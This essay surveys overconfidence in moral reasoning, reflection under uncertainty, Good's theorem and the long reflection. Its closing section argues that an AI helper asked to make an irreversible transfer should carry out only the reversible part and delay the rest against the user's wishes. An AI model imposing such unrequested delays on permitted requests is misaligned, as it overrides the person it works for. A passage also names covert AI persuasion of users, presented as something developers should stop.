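One of the more troubling results from 2012 did not recur. This time, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first, and 62 per cent after reading it second. But only 66 philosophers saw the cases in conditions close to the original ones and had not heard of the earlier research, too few for a proper comparison. On another principle, about harming someone face to face, the philosophers' answers did depend on whether they had read about a push or a trapdoor. So the evidence that irrelevant details sway philosophers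 is good for judgements about particular cases but mixed for general principles. Such details may have less effect on a theory that someone has worked on for years than on an answer to a questionnaire.

### Whether expertise helps

Philosophers responded to earlier experiments on untrained people by arguing that the results need not apply to people with years of training. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes this "expertise defence". Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested it in a 2022 paper with the same title. They looked for five known biases in expert ethicists and laypeople, and found that even the experts showed some of them, though they did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this small advantage was not enough to support the defence in its usual form.

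Tobia et al. studied actor–observer bias, the tendency to judge an act differently depending on whether you imagine doing it yourself or watching someone else do it. According to Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the philosophers in this research were about as biased as other people, but in the opposite direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite evidence that philosophers reason better than others on some tasks. In that work, philosophers did better on simple math problems that invite a wrong first answer, and philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments.

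The philosopher Regina Rini found the order effects puzzling. If someone asks Peter Singer whether people must help the distant poor, he doesn't need to work out an answer, because he has defended one for decades. Philosophers who already have a view on boxcars should likewise report it, whatever the order of the questions. Rini suggested that those whose answers shifted may never have had a settled view. That would do little harm as long as they didn't build theories on those judgements.

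The researchers in the 2015 study checked this suggestion by asking the philosophers whether they had held a stable opinion about the boxcar cases and double effect before the experiment. Forty per cent said they had, and the order effects were no smaller among them. Rini replied that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable, so the question may not have identified the philosophers whose opinions really were stable. The group was also small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But if the result holds up, a confident thinker can't assume that her judgements are stable just because they feel stable.

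### What the figures say about overconfidence

None of these experiments measured overconfidence directly. People are overconfident when they are surer than their accuracy warrants, so researchers would need to know how sure people are and which answers are correct. Nobody has established the correct answers to boxcar cases. A philosopher whose judgement changes with the order of the questions may also know that it is shaky, and so not be overconfident. The results also don't show that every philosopher is affected, and many might give the same answers in either order.

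The spread of opinion among philosophers is another source of evidence. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 philosophers for PhilPapers. Sixty-two per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. On what makes acts right, 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which is based on good character; 32 per cent deontology, based on duties; and 31 per cent consequentialism, based only on outcomes. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

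Disagreement on this scale limits how many philosophers can be right. If either realism or anti-realism is true, at most about 70 per cent of those who took a side were right. If they were on average 90 per cent sure, they would be overconfident as a group. However, the survey also counted people who only leaned towards a view, so average confidence may be much lower. The split over virtue, duty and outcomes is even harder to interpret, because several of these answers might be defensible if Gloor is right that morality is under-defined.

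Gloor has also questioned whether disagreement among experts should make people doubt their own views. Many of these experts are very confident themselves, and if such confidence is foolish, it is unclear why anyone should treat them as experts whose disagreement matters. But an expert chess player can still overrate her chances of winning, and confident philosophers could likewise understand the arguments well while overrating their own conclusions.

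### Reflecting alone and with others

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith thinks reflection is much less useful than philosophers suppose. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, finds two arguments for this in his work. Kornblith argues that reflection is reliable only if people can identify why they hold their beliefs, and that psychology shows they often can't. He also argues that reflection must lead people to change their minds for the better, but doesn't.

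Ambardekar rejects the first argument. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without knowing why he suspects the accused. In the same way, the confident thinker can ask whether her premises support her theory, even if an admired teacher first drew her to it. This is a fair reply, but it depends on her still being able to judge that support well, and her years of attachment to the theory give reason to doubt that she can.

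Ambardekar accepts that reflection has to change minds for the better, and doesn't claim that it does when people reflect alone. But people also reflect together, as when someone who disagrees asks for their reasons, and Kornblith's evidence doesn't show that this kind of reflection fails. Ambardekar sees some grounds for optimism about shared reflection but doesn't claim to have shown that it is reliable.

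People who don't share a thinker's biases may catch mistakes she can't see. Even a large number of colleagues will help her little if they studied with her, work on the same theory and learned to dismiss the same objections. A critic from a rival school is more likely to notice what they all miss, but the thinker is also more likely to find his objections weak.

### When an equally good judge disagrees

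Suppose two friends each work out in their heads each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and they have been right equally often in the past. David Christensen used this example in 2007 to argue that both friends should become much less sure of their answers. Their disagreement gives each of them higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is rather than about the question itself.

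The first friend might reason that the share is $43, so the other friend must have made the mistake. Adam Elga argued in the same year that if she reasoned this way in every disagreement, she would build up a long record of her friend's errors and conclude that she was better at arithmetic, without once checking an answer. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, notes that Christensen's principle of Independence is meant to rule it out. Under this principle, someone whose belief is challenged must not use the reasoning behind that belief to decide how seriously to take the challenge.

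The confident thinker breaks this principle if she decides that her critics lack rigour because they reject her theory. She may have a better excuse than the diner, though, because moral theories have no track record comparable to the diners' past sums. Elga himself noted that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither side may have had good reason to regard the other as an equally good judge. The thinker could say the same about a critic who rejects half of her moral outlook.

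But once she sets aside everything they dispute, she may have little left to judge either of them by. She then can't show that the critic is her equal or that she is the better judge. Elga's point means she doesn't have to split the difference with every opponent, but it gives her no reason to be as sure as she is.

Critics also argue that the rule undermines itself. Many able philosophers deny that people should move towards the views of equally good judges, so anyone who follows the rule should become less confident in it, and perhaps stop following it. In 2010, Elga answered that a basic method for forming opinions has to make an exception for itself. He compared it to a consumer magazine that reviews both toasters and other consumer magazines. It can't recommend one toaster and also recommend a rival magazine that tells readers to buy a different toaster, because nobody could follow both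 recommendations.

The confident thinker might ask why her moral theory can't have the same exemption. One answer is that the magazine can't give consistent advice without the exception, whereas she could doubt her theory and still have a consistent way of deciding what to believe. The diner also doesn't need a complete theory of disagreement to see that she should add up the bill again. At most, the objection defeats a strict rule of always deferring to equals. Someone who is unsure how much disagreement matters still has a reason to be less than certain when others disagree with her.

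### When to keep a conclusion after a warning

Sometimes the higher-order evidence is a reliable source's warning that doesn't identify any particular error. Suppose someone with an excellent record tells the confident thinker that theories developed the way hers was are usually wrong. If her reasoning happens to be sound, the warning is misleading, but she can't tell that it is.

Agolli describes three views of the person's position. Some philosophers think the warning removes her justification for the theory, so she should give it up. Michael Titelbaum thinks she should reject the warning if her reasoning was sound. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio allows that she could be justified both in believing the theory and in judging that she isn't justified in believing it. Someone who believes a thing while judging that she has no justification for it is "epistemically akratic", by analogy with a person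 who acts against her better judgement.

Lasonen-Aarnio still criticises people who ignore credible warnings, because most such warnings are right and habitually heeding them works better than habitually ignoring them. Heeding only the accurate ones would be best, but she thinks people can't normally do this, since they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to notice.

Agolli's paper is about AI agents, which might differ from people. An agent might have an internal signal that tracks whether its reasoning was sound and affects which conclusions it keeps, even though it can't consult that signal when it assesses its own work. Agolli admits that no study has shown this in any current system. But we can still ask how reliable any signal, in a person or a machine, would have to be to justify keeping a conclusion after a warning.

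Let π be the share of warned conclusions that are well-founded, meaning that sound reasoning produced them. Keeping one of these is worth *v*, while holding on to an ill-founded one costs *w*. Suppose the signal appears in a share *p* of the well-founded cases and a share *q* of the ill-founded ones. Someone who keeps a conclusion whenever the signal appears gains π*pv* on average and loses (1 − π)*qw*. Giving up every warned conclusion gains and loses nothing. So she should keep a conclusion on the strength of the signal only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means:

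*p/q > (1 − π)w / (πv)*

In Agolli's example, warnings are right nine times out of ten, so π is 0.1, and a bad conclusion does as much harm as a good one does good. The right-hand side is then 0.9 divided by 0.1, so the signal has to be more than nine times as likely in well-founded cases as in ill-founded ones. Agolli imagines a signal that appears in 95 per cent of well-founded cases and 5 per cent of ill-founded ones, which makes it 19 times as likely. The table shows the results for 1,000 conclusions that drew warnings. The last column assumes instead that a bad conclusion does ten times as much harm as a good one does good.

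| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score if *w* = *v* = 1 | Score if *w* = 10 and *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every warned conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 | −355 |
| Keep every warned conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 | −8,900 |

With the greater loss, the signal would have to be more than 90 times as likely in well-founded cases as in others, and even Agolli's very good signal does not reach that ratio.

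The confident thinker's feeling of certainty, her most obvious signal, is probably much weaker than this. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 per cent of people with sound theories feel as sure as she does, and so do 60 per cent of people with unsound ones. The feeling is then only one and a half times as likely when the theory is sound. Even if wrongly keeping a theory were no worse than wrongly abandoning it, the feeling would justify keeping one after a warning only if more than 40 per cent of theories that drew such a warning were sound.

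Nobody knows the real figures for moral theories, because nobody can count the sound ones. She can't use the rule to find out whether her theory is true, but it shows that to be confident, she needs a reason that people with unsound theories seldom have.

Agolli's example also counts against giving in to every self-doubt. In a more detailed version, the agent's assessment of its own reasoning is right in 920 of 1,000 warned cases. But in 101 cases the agent keeps a conclusion that this assessment rejects, and 57 of those conclusions are well-founded. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how reliable someone's doubts are in the few cases where they conflict with a good signal.

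The doubts are still useful in those cases. Of the conclusions the agent keeps despite doubts, 44 in 101 are ill-founded, compared with 1 in 39 of those it keeps without doubts. Agolli suggests that an agent may be right both to keep believing a conclusion and to check it or postpone an irreversible act. By the same reasoning, the confident thinker could keep her theory and hold off on binding the endowment.

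### Dai's comparison with cryptography

Wei Dai thinks that people who work on AI safety often trust their own philosophical ideas too much. In a 2025 LessWrong post, *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, he recalls an internship in the cryptography department of a large software company. His boss asked him to attack a random number generator that someone in another department had designed and wanted to use in a product. Dai had no experience with such attacks, but he soon found a way to predict the generator's output, and the designer switched to an established method.

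Cryptographers have learned from many stories like this how easily someone can feel sure of a system that a beginner can break. They tell people not to "roll your own crypto" and advise newcomers to use a published method that experts have tried and failed to break for years.

Dai wishes philosophers had a similar rule, but he sees two obstacles. A critic can rarely refute a philosophical theory so decisively. Usually she can show only that it has a consequence most people find hard to believe, and a determined defender can accept that consequence. Philosophers also have no standard collection of results that everyone trusts and can use instead.

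This explains how an intelligent person could remain overconfident all her life. The designer of the generator changed his mind because the intern's predictions came true. But if a critic points out that the confident thinker's theory would require her to neglect her own children, she can treat this as a surprising discovery instead of a reason to doubt the theory.

The missing collection of results is also a problem for Dai's advice. A programmer who gives up his own cipher can quickly switch to a better one, but if the thinker gives up her moral theory, she still has to decide what to do with the endowment, and any way of deciding relies on some view about what matters. Dai's comparison is therefore a stronger argument against relying entirely on one theory than against continuing to develop theories.

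### Whether philosophy is a safe route to good values

Dai still thinks careful philosophical reasoning is the main tool people have for working out what to value. He admits that people in his own community, LessWrong, gain status by pointing out where others have not been careful or sceptical enough, and that to an outsider this must look as absurd as any other status game. He thinks the community was lucky to compete over the right thing.

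Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI, disagreed with him in a discussion on the site. Ngo thinks philosophical reasoning is one of the riskier ways to reach good values. He said that educated elites have often been the most fervent believers in communism, libertarianism and religion, while many ordinary people who nominally shared these beliefs took them less seriously. The risks of philosophy might outweigh its benefits, as with technology for redirecting asteroids. He puts more trust in rules that have worked well in many settings, such as not killing people and protecting free speech, even when nobody fully knows why they work. People can't trace all the effects of their actions, so a clever argument for breaking such a rule may overlook what makes it valuable.

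Dai replied that Ngo was lumping careful reasoning together with the vague kind usually called philosophy. He blamed social Darwinism and several failed revolutions on reasoning that wasn't careful enough, and he credited better philosophy with making AI researchers less likely to propose building one supposedly correct morality into a machine. He agreed that a little philosophy can leave someone worse off than none, and said he doesn't urge people to take it up.

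Ngo suspected that Dai was using "careful thinking" to mean whatever he believed had made him successful. Dai himself said that Yudkowsky, the leading figure on LessWrong, had spent years pursuing a dangerous plan to build the first general AI and make it safe. Ngo thought that if the best-known advocate of careful reasoning could go so wrong on his main subject, it was hard to see who counted as careful.

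Both offered only examples, and each could choose ones that suited him. But Ngo's question is serious for the confident thinker, who is sure she has been careful. If people can recognise careful reasoning only by its results, advice to reason carefully won't help her before she acts.

Dai and Ngo disagree more about philosophy than about her case. Dai thinks the firmest result of careful reasoning so far is that people are still very far from knowing what they should value. Ngo distrusts early commitment to any detailed system of values. Neither view gives her much reason to bind the endowment to a single theory.

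They also nearly agreed about how to think. Ngo said he reaches good ideas by proposing many rough ones and improving them. Dai had no objection, as long as people don't sound too sure of their rough ideas and step in when others take those ideas too seriously. He added that people can do careful thinking together.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

A person can take all this too far and stop trusting her own reasoning about anything. Yudkowsky has argued against what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people should give up claims to special insight and defer to some wider body of opinion. Supporters of the view point out that most people think their own way of reasoning is better than average, and they can't all be right. Anyone who claims to be an exception is relying on the reasoning that is in question.

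Yudkowsky objects that this throws away evidence. Someone who has studied common biases and practised judging her own accuracy has more evidence about her reliability than her own approval of her methods. He gives the example of the first superintelligent machine. Before it existed, everyone who believed they were far more intelligent than any human was deluded, and many of them were in psychiatric hospitals. If the machine considered only that fact, it would conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient too.

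Yudkowsky also asked a supporter of modesty why he didn't believe in God when most people do. The man said, "Just no." Yudkowsky argued that anyone who makes one such exception is already using his own judgement to decide when to defer, and can't forbid others to do the same.

Supporters of modesty often ask what would happen if a crackpot used the same defence. Yudkowsky answers with a programmers' saying that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code. He thinks it is pointless to design advice about reasoning around crackpots, because they can misuse any such advice.

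He does think people should sometimes defer, and gives a case from his own work. He and his colleague Anna Salamon were planning lessons on how to give up failing projects despite what one has already spent on them. He wanted to write a careful script that local groups could follow, while she wanted to find volunteers and improvise. She still disagreed after hearing his reasons, but he trusted his own view over hers. The script took two months and failed badly. He concluded that he had been wrong about whose judgement to trust as well as about the lesson, and became much more reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons.

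Yudkowsky is right that the confident thinker may count what she knows about herself, but under Agolli's rule that knowledge has to set her apart from people who are confident and wrong. The superintelligent machine could point to things it can do that no patient can. The thinker's years of study, precise definitions and answers to every published objection don't set her apart if nine other philosophers have the same qualifications and all ten defend incompatible theories. At least nine of those theories are false, so the qualifications don't help show which one, if any, is true.

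Yudkowsky also saw his lesson fail with the people he hoped to teach, and he learned something from this that further thought hadn't shown him. Although her theory can't fail in that way, her ability to judge arguments can. A colleague could give her arguments for and against her theory, with an error hidden in half of each kind. If she caught the errors in the opposing arguments but missed them in the supporting ones, she would know that she was judging arguments more leniently when they favoured her theory. A good score would be evidence about her judgement that didn't depend on her own opinion of it, though it wouldn't prove the theory.

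## Precautions for reflection on values when the stakes are high

A poor score on a test like that would give the confident thinker a reason to wait before binding the endowment. But while she waits, the people the money could help go without it, and reflecting under bad conditions could leave her with worse values than she has now. She needs to know when reflection is worth the delay and the risk, and how to protect herself while she reflects.

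### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, a person never lowers her expected utility by looking at free information before she chooses. Expected utility is the average of how good the possible results would be, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Suppose she has to choose an act A without knowing which state of the world S she is in, and she could first run a free test with possible results E. The proof compares two plans:

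*choosing now = max over A of Σ P(S) U(A, S)*

*testing first = Σ P(E) [max over A of Σ P(S | E) U(A, S)]*

U(A, S) is the value of act A in state S. If she chooses now, she has to pick the one act that does best on average across all the states, but if she tests first, she can pick the best act for each result. Testing first can't be worse, because she could ignore the test and do what she would have done without it. It is better if the test might lead her to a better choice.

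Suppose the endowment could pay for a new teaching method, worth 10 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, or for school meals, which are reliably worth 5. The trustees think the method has a 60 per cent chance of working, so it is worth 6 on average and they would choose it. If a free trial would show them whether it works, they would pay for the method 60 per cent of the time and for meals otherwise, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8, on average.

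Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back before Good, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

The argument holds only if getting the information takes no money, time or effort and does not change what the person's acts would achieve. She must also revise her beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability and expect to act sensibly on what she learns. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can do harm because of how other people respond when someone acquires it. For example, trustees who order a public inquiry into a school might frighten off its other donors. Buchak's cautious Mary is a different kind of exception, because she gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a choice.

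Philosophers disagree about how to describe the exceptions to Good's theorem. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's general conclusion clearly false. According to Wheeler, the traditional view is that apparent exceptions involve a hidden drawback to learning, which the person has to weigh against the benefit of a better choice. On either view, the confident thinker has to check that her own case meets the theorem's conditions before appealing to it.

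Good also took the person's values as given. A trial can show the trustees whether children learn more with the new method, but not how much learning matters compared with having enough to eat.

### A similar theorem about values

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar result for people who are unsure of their own values. They imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and quarrel over it. At first, each thinks they can only divide it or fight for it. When they consider the ways they could divide it, they discover that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. Giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker therefore suits both of them better than the half each had expected.

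In the model for a single person, someone starts with a broadly described option, such as spending the endowment on education. Reflection divides it into two narrower options, say nursery schools and university scholarships. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values she will give them after reflection, and let *q* be the probability that spending on education would have meant nursery schools. She doesn't know these numbers yet, but London and Mohseni assume two things about what she expects:

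- The value she now gives to spending on education equals the value she expects to give it after reflection, which is the average of *qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂.
- She thinks there is some chance that *u*₁ and *u*₂ will differ.

The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is greater if they differ and both have some weight. So she expects the better of the two narrower options to be worth more than the broad one. Suppose *q* is one half and spending on education is worth 5 to her. If she finds that nursery schools are worth 8 and scholarships 2, she can gain 3 by choosing nursery schools.

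Reflection also takes time. If the time spent on each round has the same value and the expected gains shrink, she should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least the value of that time. With invented gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and time worth 0.8 per round, she should stop after three rounds, with a net gain of 4.6.

London and Mohseni also show that reflection can sometimes remove a conflict between values, so that a person doesn't have to decide how much each one counts. Marta is torn between giving money to her brother's shop and giving it to strangers in greater need. Suppose she realises that her brother would rather borrow the money than accept a gift, and that it would do as much good abroad once he had paid it back. Lending it to him is then better for him than a gift and no worse for the strangers than giving it to them now. The theorem shows only that she has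 some chance of finding such an option if her uncertainty about what reflection would reveal allows for one.

London and Mohseni conclude that a rational person should refine her values first and then pursue them as fully as possible. This is sensible advice for Marta, but it rests on two assumptions that cause trouble in the report's hard cases. The first is that the value she gives something now is the value she expects to give it later. This fails for the believer, who expects that decades among sceptics would make her value worship less. London and Mohseni set such cases aside and model someone who works out more exactly what her existing commitments mean, not someone transformed by an experience. The second assumption is that she thinks reflection could show her something new. The confident thinker may not meet this condition. If she is certain that reflection would teach her nothing,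 she expects no gain from it, although people that certain often have the most need to reflect.

A further problem is that, even when both conditions hold, the theorem measures the gain by the values the person has after reflecting. Suppose nursery schools and scholarships are equally worthwhile by every standard she accepts, and a charming speaker leads her to rate them at 8 and 2 instead of 5 each. If she had thought a speaker equally likely to push her the other way, both conditions would be met, and the theorem would count a gain of 3 even though she has gained nothing. A passing mood could have the same effect. The theorem gives a good reason to look at one's options in more detail, but it can't show that any particular way of reflecting improves a person's values.

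### A numerical illustration

A simpler model makes the reliability of reflection explicit. All its figures are invented. Let *p* be the chance that acting now is right, *r* the chance that reflection would lead to the right answer, and *c* the share of the value that is lost by waiting. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth nothing. Acting now is then worth *p* on average, and reflecting first is worth *r*(1 − *c*). The confident thinker should reflect if

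*r*(1 − *c*) > *p*

Suppose *r* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.02, so that reflecting is worth 0.9 × 0.98, or 0.882. If she thinks she is already 95 per cent likely to be right, she will act now. But if her real chance is 60 per cent, she loses 0.282 by acting, more than a quarter of the value of a right answer.

| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of reflecting first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
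| Her own estimate: *p* = 0.95, *r* = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.882 | Act now |
| Her real chance is lower: *p* = 0.6, *r* = 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.882 | Reflect |
| Someone also manipulates her reflection: *p* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.49 | Act now |

By Good's theorem, if reflection only gave the confident thinker free information and she used it well, *r* could not be lower than *p*, because she could always keep her present answer. By putting *r* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.95, she implies that reflection would mislead her more often than it would correct her. The believer thinks this about sceptical reflection, but the confident thinker can't easily give it as her reason, because she says she handles objections well. If she raises *r* to 0.97, reflecting is worth 0.951, and she will still see almost no point in waiting.

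When a mistake could do more harm, she has more reason to reflect, but her overconfidence makes reflecting look worse to her. Suppose a wrong answer does harm of size *L* instead of being worth nothing. The advantage of reflecting is then (*r* − *p*)(1 + *L*) − *rc*. If *L* is 5 and her real chance of being right is 0.6, reflecting is better by 1.782. By her own estimate, it is worse by 0.318, compared with 0.068 when a wrong answer did no harm. She therefore needs a reason to doubt her estimate of *p*, and the studies of philosophers give her one, although they don't give her a figure to use instead.

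The last row of the table shows that high stakes alone do not justify reflection. With *p* at 0.6 and *c* at 0.02, reflection is worth doing only if it would reach the right answer more than about 61 per cent of the time.

Realists and anti-realists can both use this model, though they will mean different things by "right". If her values are under-defined, more than one answer may count as right.

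### Pitfalls and precautions

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor lists several ways reflection can go wrong under ideal conditions, which he imagines as a house by a lake with an AI adviser and simulated copies of oneself. Most of these pitfalls have counterparts in ordinary reflection, and people can take precautions against them.

Gloor uses the term "value attack" for an attempt to influence the outcome of a person's reflection by interfering with the conditions in which it takes place. A relative does something similar if he controls which visitors a sick man sees while the man rewrites his will. One precaution is to reflect several times under independent conditions and compare the results. If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of corrupting any one attempt, the chance of corrupting at least two out of three is about 10 per cent, provided the attempts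 are independent. If the same adviser takes part in all three, the chance may still be 20 per cent.

Pleasure can draw people into an addiction trap. Gloor imagines someone who asks for a simulation to learn about different kinds of pleasure, stays in it for centuries, and forgets the ideals that made her curious. She could set a time limit before she starts and ask someone outside to enforce it. Research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) supports choosing the limit in advance. It shows that people often plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are far off, then take the lesser one when it becomes available. These studies concern everyday choices, such as those about money and health, so they support the general idea of setting limits in advance more than any particular safeguard.

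Some arguments may persuade people by exploiting quirks of the mind. Gloor's example, borrowed from the Narnia stories, is a sweet so delicious that many people would give up all their other values for more of it. To them, this might feel like becoming convinced of a morality centred on sweets. A critic who had never tasted the sweet could check what reasons remained when the case for it was written down plainly. This test can also fail, because L. A. Paul may be right that people can learn some things only by experience. A summary of parenthood may not convince someone who would be right to value it.

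Delay could also help by letting a temporary effect wear off before anyone acts on it. According to research that Kanwal and Tran review, hunger and arousal change what people find desirable in the moment, which is a reason to return to a decision on different days and in different moods. But the delay has to be long enough. The philosophers who had to wait 15 seconds and consider both sides were just as susceptible to order effects as the rest. That result is evidence against relying on very short pauses, but it shows little about waiting for months.

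The same experiments give good evidence that the order of cases can affect people's judgements, which is a reason to vary the order. Doing so can show that a conclusion depends on the order, but not which conclusion is better. It is also hard for one person to do alone. Marta can't unread the first essay, so unless she has a simulated copy, she must compare herself with similar people who read the essays in the opposite order.

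Gloor also worries about subtle pressure from AI assistants. Even an assistant meant to be neutral has to choose words and examples, and it may wrongly assume that it knows the user's values better than she does. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably help form their users' preferences. They cite an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between certain pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose across the whole group. A person could consult assistants from different developers and ask each to make the best case against her view. But assistants trained on similar data may share a slant, so she would still need human critics.

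Kanwal and Tran want developers to judge AI systems partly by how they change people's preferences over time. They say, among other things, that people should be able to endorse the changes on reflection and that manipulation should be limited. But endorsement afterwards is a weak safeguard because, as Carlsmith observed, brainwashing can produce it too. Asking people beforehand which methods of persuasion they accept would be safer.

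It may be difficult to say which methods of persuasion are unfair. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, suspects that people can't defend themselves against AI persuasion until they solve metaphilosophy, the problem of what good philosophical reasoning is, and that this could take decades. He may be right about the hardest cases, but some limits don't depend on solving it. A town can restrict the volume of loudspeakers without deciding which speaker is right. Similarly, a developer could stop a system from secretly testing thousands of versions of an argument to find the one that works best on a particular user.

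Finally, reflection itself can go wrong. Gloor thinks a person might break down in such strange surroundings, or impulsively commit to a set of values just to finish the task. A waiting period between reaching a conclusion and making it permanent would guard against the impulse, but it would help less if she has grown attached to her conclusion. Kanwal and Tran cite a meta-analysis confirming that people persist in failing projects because of what they have already invested. This supports using critics who have invested nothing in the theory.

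It helps to act in reversible steps where possible. The confident thinker could give away the endowment's income each year while she thinks about what to do with the principal. People benefit while she reflects, so *c* falls, and she may learn from how the grants turn out.

The precautions can conflict. Gloor describes a very strict procedure in which a person answers a fixed series of yes-or-no questions and her answers determine her values. Its designers could ensure it never produced fanatics, but he thinks many people, including himself, would refuse it because they could not understand or control the result well enough. He also points out that human fallibility is equally a reason not to settle one's values now and not to expect too much from later reflection.

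### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed similar precautions for humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that people should first make themselves safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take as long as they need to work out what kind of future to aim for before they do anything irreversible. He calls this second stage the long reflection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill describes a similar ideal of a stable world in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate what makes a good life and a good society.

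The numerical model shows why a long reflection is attractive. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, a century of waiting uses up a ten-thousandth of that time, so even a slight improvement in the final choice would outweigh the delay. But this calculation leaves out the people who are ill or poor during that century. They can't get the time back, so a long reflection would be defensible only if people kept helping them while it lasted.

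The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a crazy bad idea in a 2021 blog post. He argued that many small changes add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries, he said, would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and in practice would require a world government. He also argued that people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and that some would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required wide agreement, a small group could keep it going forever. Felix Stocker's 2020 essay, *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had also criticised the idea and questioned whether humanity could hold itself back in this way.

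Hanson's objection is strongest against a plan to stop all lasting change, and weaker against a short list of forbidden acts, such as giving a government or an AI system power that no later generation could take back. MacAskill recognised a version of the problem, since people may have to fix some institutions in place to keep anyone from fixing everything else. But even a short list needs someone to enforce it, and people's values would keep changing in the meantime for reasons unrelated to good arguments.

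One proposal is to improve people's ability to reflect and to organise public debate so that better arguments win. Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that the vast majority seem to lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He thinks a solution would need at least some kind of breakthrough in metaphilosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept.

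That may be too demanding. People with different ideas of good reasoning can still agree to leave each other room to think, as believers and sceptics do in many countries. In a podcast interview with Dai, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked whether a good future depends on philosophical agreement or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

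Dai favours a more limited measure, a long pause in AI development. Someone suggested that a pause would achieve much more if it came later, when AI systems could help with the thinking. Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would set a precedent and make later ones more useful. He also expects AI to be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at mathematics or coding, because training depends on large amounts of data or quick feedback, which philosophy lacks. But he has allowed that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because scientists have to wait for experiments and philosophers mostly don't.

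### What an AI helper should do

Suppose a man tells his AI system to sign his house over to a movement he joined last month, and says he doesn't want to discuss it. The system could obey him, advise him or make him wait.

If he were only asking to subscribe to the movement's newsletter, the AI should obey, because he could cancel at any time. Obedience is also the simplest way to avoid the danger Berlin described, in which someone else claims to know what a person really wants. But if the man can't get the house back, obeying him makes the outcome depend entirely on his judgement today. Some people hope to make AI safe by ensuring that its users can always correct it or switch it off, but that won't help a user who doesn't think anything needs correcting.

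Dai hopes for AI systems that are competent and critical moral advisers. He fears systems that do whatever people seem to want and give flattering advice only when people think to ask for it. In this case, a critical adviser could make one short remark, even if the man doesn't want a discussion. It might ask whether he knows that the transfer is final, or mention that he could let the movement use the house for a year first. This is close to the restraint Yudkowsky recommends between friends.

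Giving advice on the values themselves is riskier. Dai thinks AI systems may become better at making ideas sound plausible, including the user's own bad ideas, than at making progress in philosophy. He compares a philosophical problem to a tree of arguments, objections and replies that grows exponentially, so nobody knows how much of it to explore before trusting a conclusion. Philosophers who have read the same part of the tree already disagree about what to conclude from it. AI systems could extend the tree much faster than anyone can read it, and people might be tempted to let the systems draw the conclusions too.

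In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the writer known as Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about AI systems doing good philosophy, but thinks the biggest part of the challenge is that people generally can't verify philosophical answers. Another episode of Forethought's podcast discusses the related problem of whether people could tell that an AI system was better at philosophy than any human. Users can't judge such an adviser by whether its conclusions seem right, since a merely persuasive system's conclusions would seem right too. They can still check its factual claims and whether it is as critical of views they dislike as of views they like.

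The best response to an irreversible request is often to carry out the reversible part now and delay the rest. The system could draft the papers, arrange for the movement to use the house, and ask the man to confirm the transfer in a month. To keep the delay from becoming a way of controlling him, its length should be fixed in advance, should not depend on the cause he wants to support, and should not be extended because he hasn't changed his mind. There should be exceptions when waiting would destroy something valuable, as it would for Buchak's would-be monk. If the man's children live in the house, their claims are a separate reason to object.

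Suppose he does reflect, but reads only the movement's own books. The system can offer him a critic's account, but he may refuse it. If the system then lengthened the delay because he had reflected badly, it would need a standard of good reflection, and people like Miller and Dai don't agree on one. It is safer to base the delay on how hard the act is to undo than on how wise the person seems. This protects people who reason badly less, but it also gives less power to whoever designs the system.

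After a month's delay, the believer would probably ask for permanent protection again with the same conviction. The system could offer her a weaker protection that lapsed every year, so that she could renew it only while free of its effects. She might reply that she fears even a single year without protection. Still, a renewal made while unprotected would be much better evidence of what she wants than one made under protection.

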